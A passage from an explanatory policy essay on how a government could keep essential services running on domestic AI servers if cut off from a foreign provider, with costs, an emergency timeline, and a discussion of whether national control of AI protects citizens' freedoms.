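Renting 23 servers for the 90 days would cost only about $2 million. But the cloud company might be subject to the same foreign government, and everyone else would be trying to rent machines that week. Even in November 2026, with no emergency, Ali Asaria of the AI company Transformer Lab said that "almost nobody has capacity available at any price". A cheaper compromise would be to pay domestic data centres for the right to take over some of their machines in an emergency.

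| Time | What the government does |
|---|---|
| Beforehand | Stores the weights and software at both sites, exports files held by foreign providers, and runs a drill twice a year |
| First hour | Ambulance dispatch, hospitals and cyber defence work by hand, then switch to the domestic servers |
| Days 1–3 | Benefits, tax and courts switch, and staff check samples of the answers |
| Days 4–30 | Engineers fix what fails, and other departments get spare capacity at night |
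| Days 31–90 | The government negotiates, looks for other suppliers and decides which services to change for good |

The login system needs the same attention as the model. If staff sign in to the domestic servers through an American company's accounts, an order that cuts off the foreign model could also lock them out of its replacement.

Server failures should not be a serious problem within 90 days. If 2% of the servers break each month and the country can't get parts, about 43 of the 46 will still work after 90 days, and it would take almost three years for the number to fall to 23. The plan depends more on how people use AI. Agents that work for hours can use far more than 40,000 tokens a day, and if average use were ten times higher, the servers alone would cost $230 million.

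The 46 servers would draw less than a megawatt, compared with Canada's 500 megawatts. Covering all the country's 5 million workers in the same way would take 2,300 servers, $1.15 billion and about 32 megawatts before cooling. Keeping essential services running is therefore a much smaller task than building an AI industry, and a government can do it first.

### Whether national control makes citizens freer

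If the plan works, the government will choose the model, own the machines, keep the logs and decide who gets capacity. It will then hold the same four powers it worried about a foreign provider having, and it also has police and courts. If someone uses a model to draft a complaint against a local benefits office, the government may care a good deal, while an American company has little reason to. Public investment also creates conflicts of interest, since Canada's government will part-own Cohere while regulating and buying AI.

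Defenders of national control can answer that people can vote against their own government or sue it, whereas the British could do neither to the US government in June. This argument is strong only in countries with fair elections and independent courts. China, for example, depends less on foreign models than almost any other country, but its government restricts what AI services may tell its citizens.

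Independence from foreign governments protects the state, but citizens need separate protections. A government could let an independent body run the emergency servers, require a court order before officials read the logs, and leave people free to use foreign and downloaded models. It could also pay for models that people can keep. Anyone in Switzerland can download Apertus, which was built by public universities, and the government can't take their copy back. Canadians will own part of Cohere through their government, but the shares won't give them a model or the right to use one.
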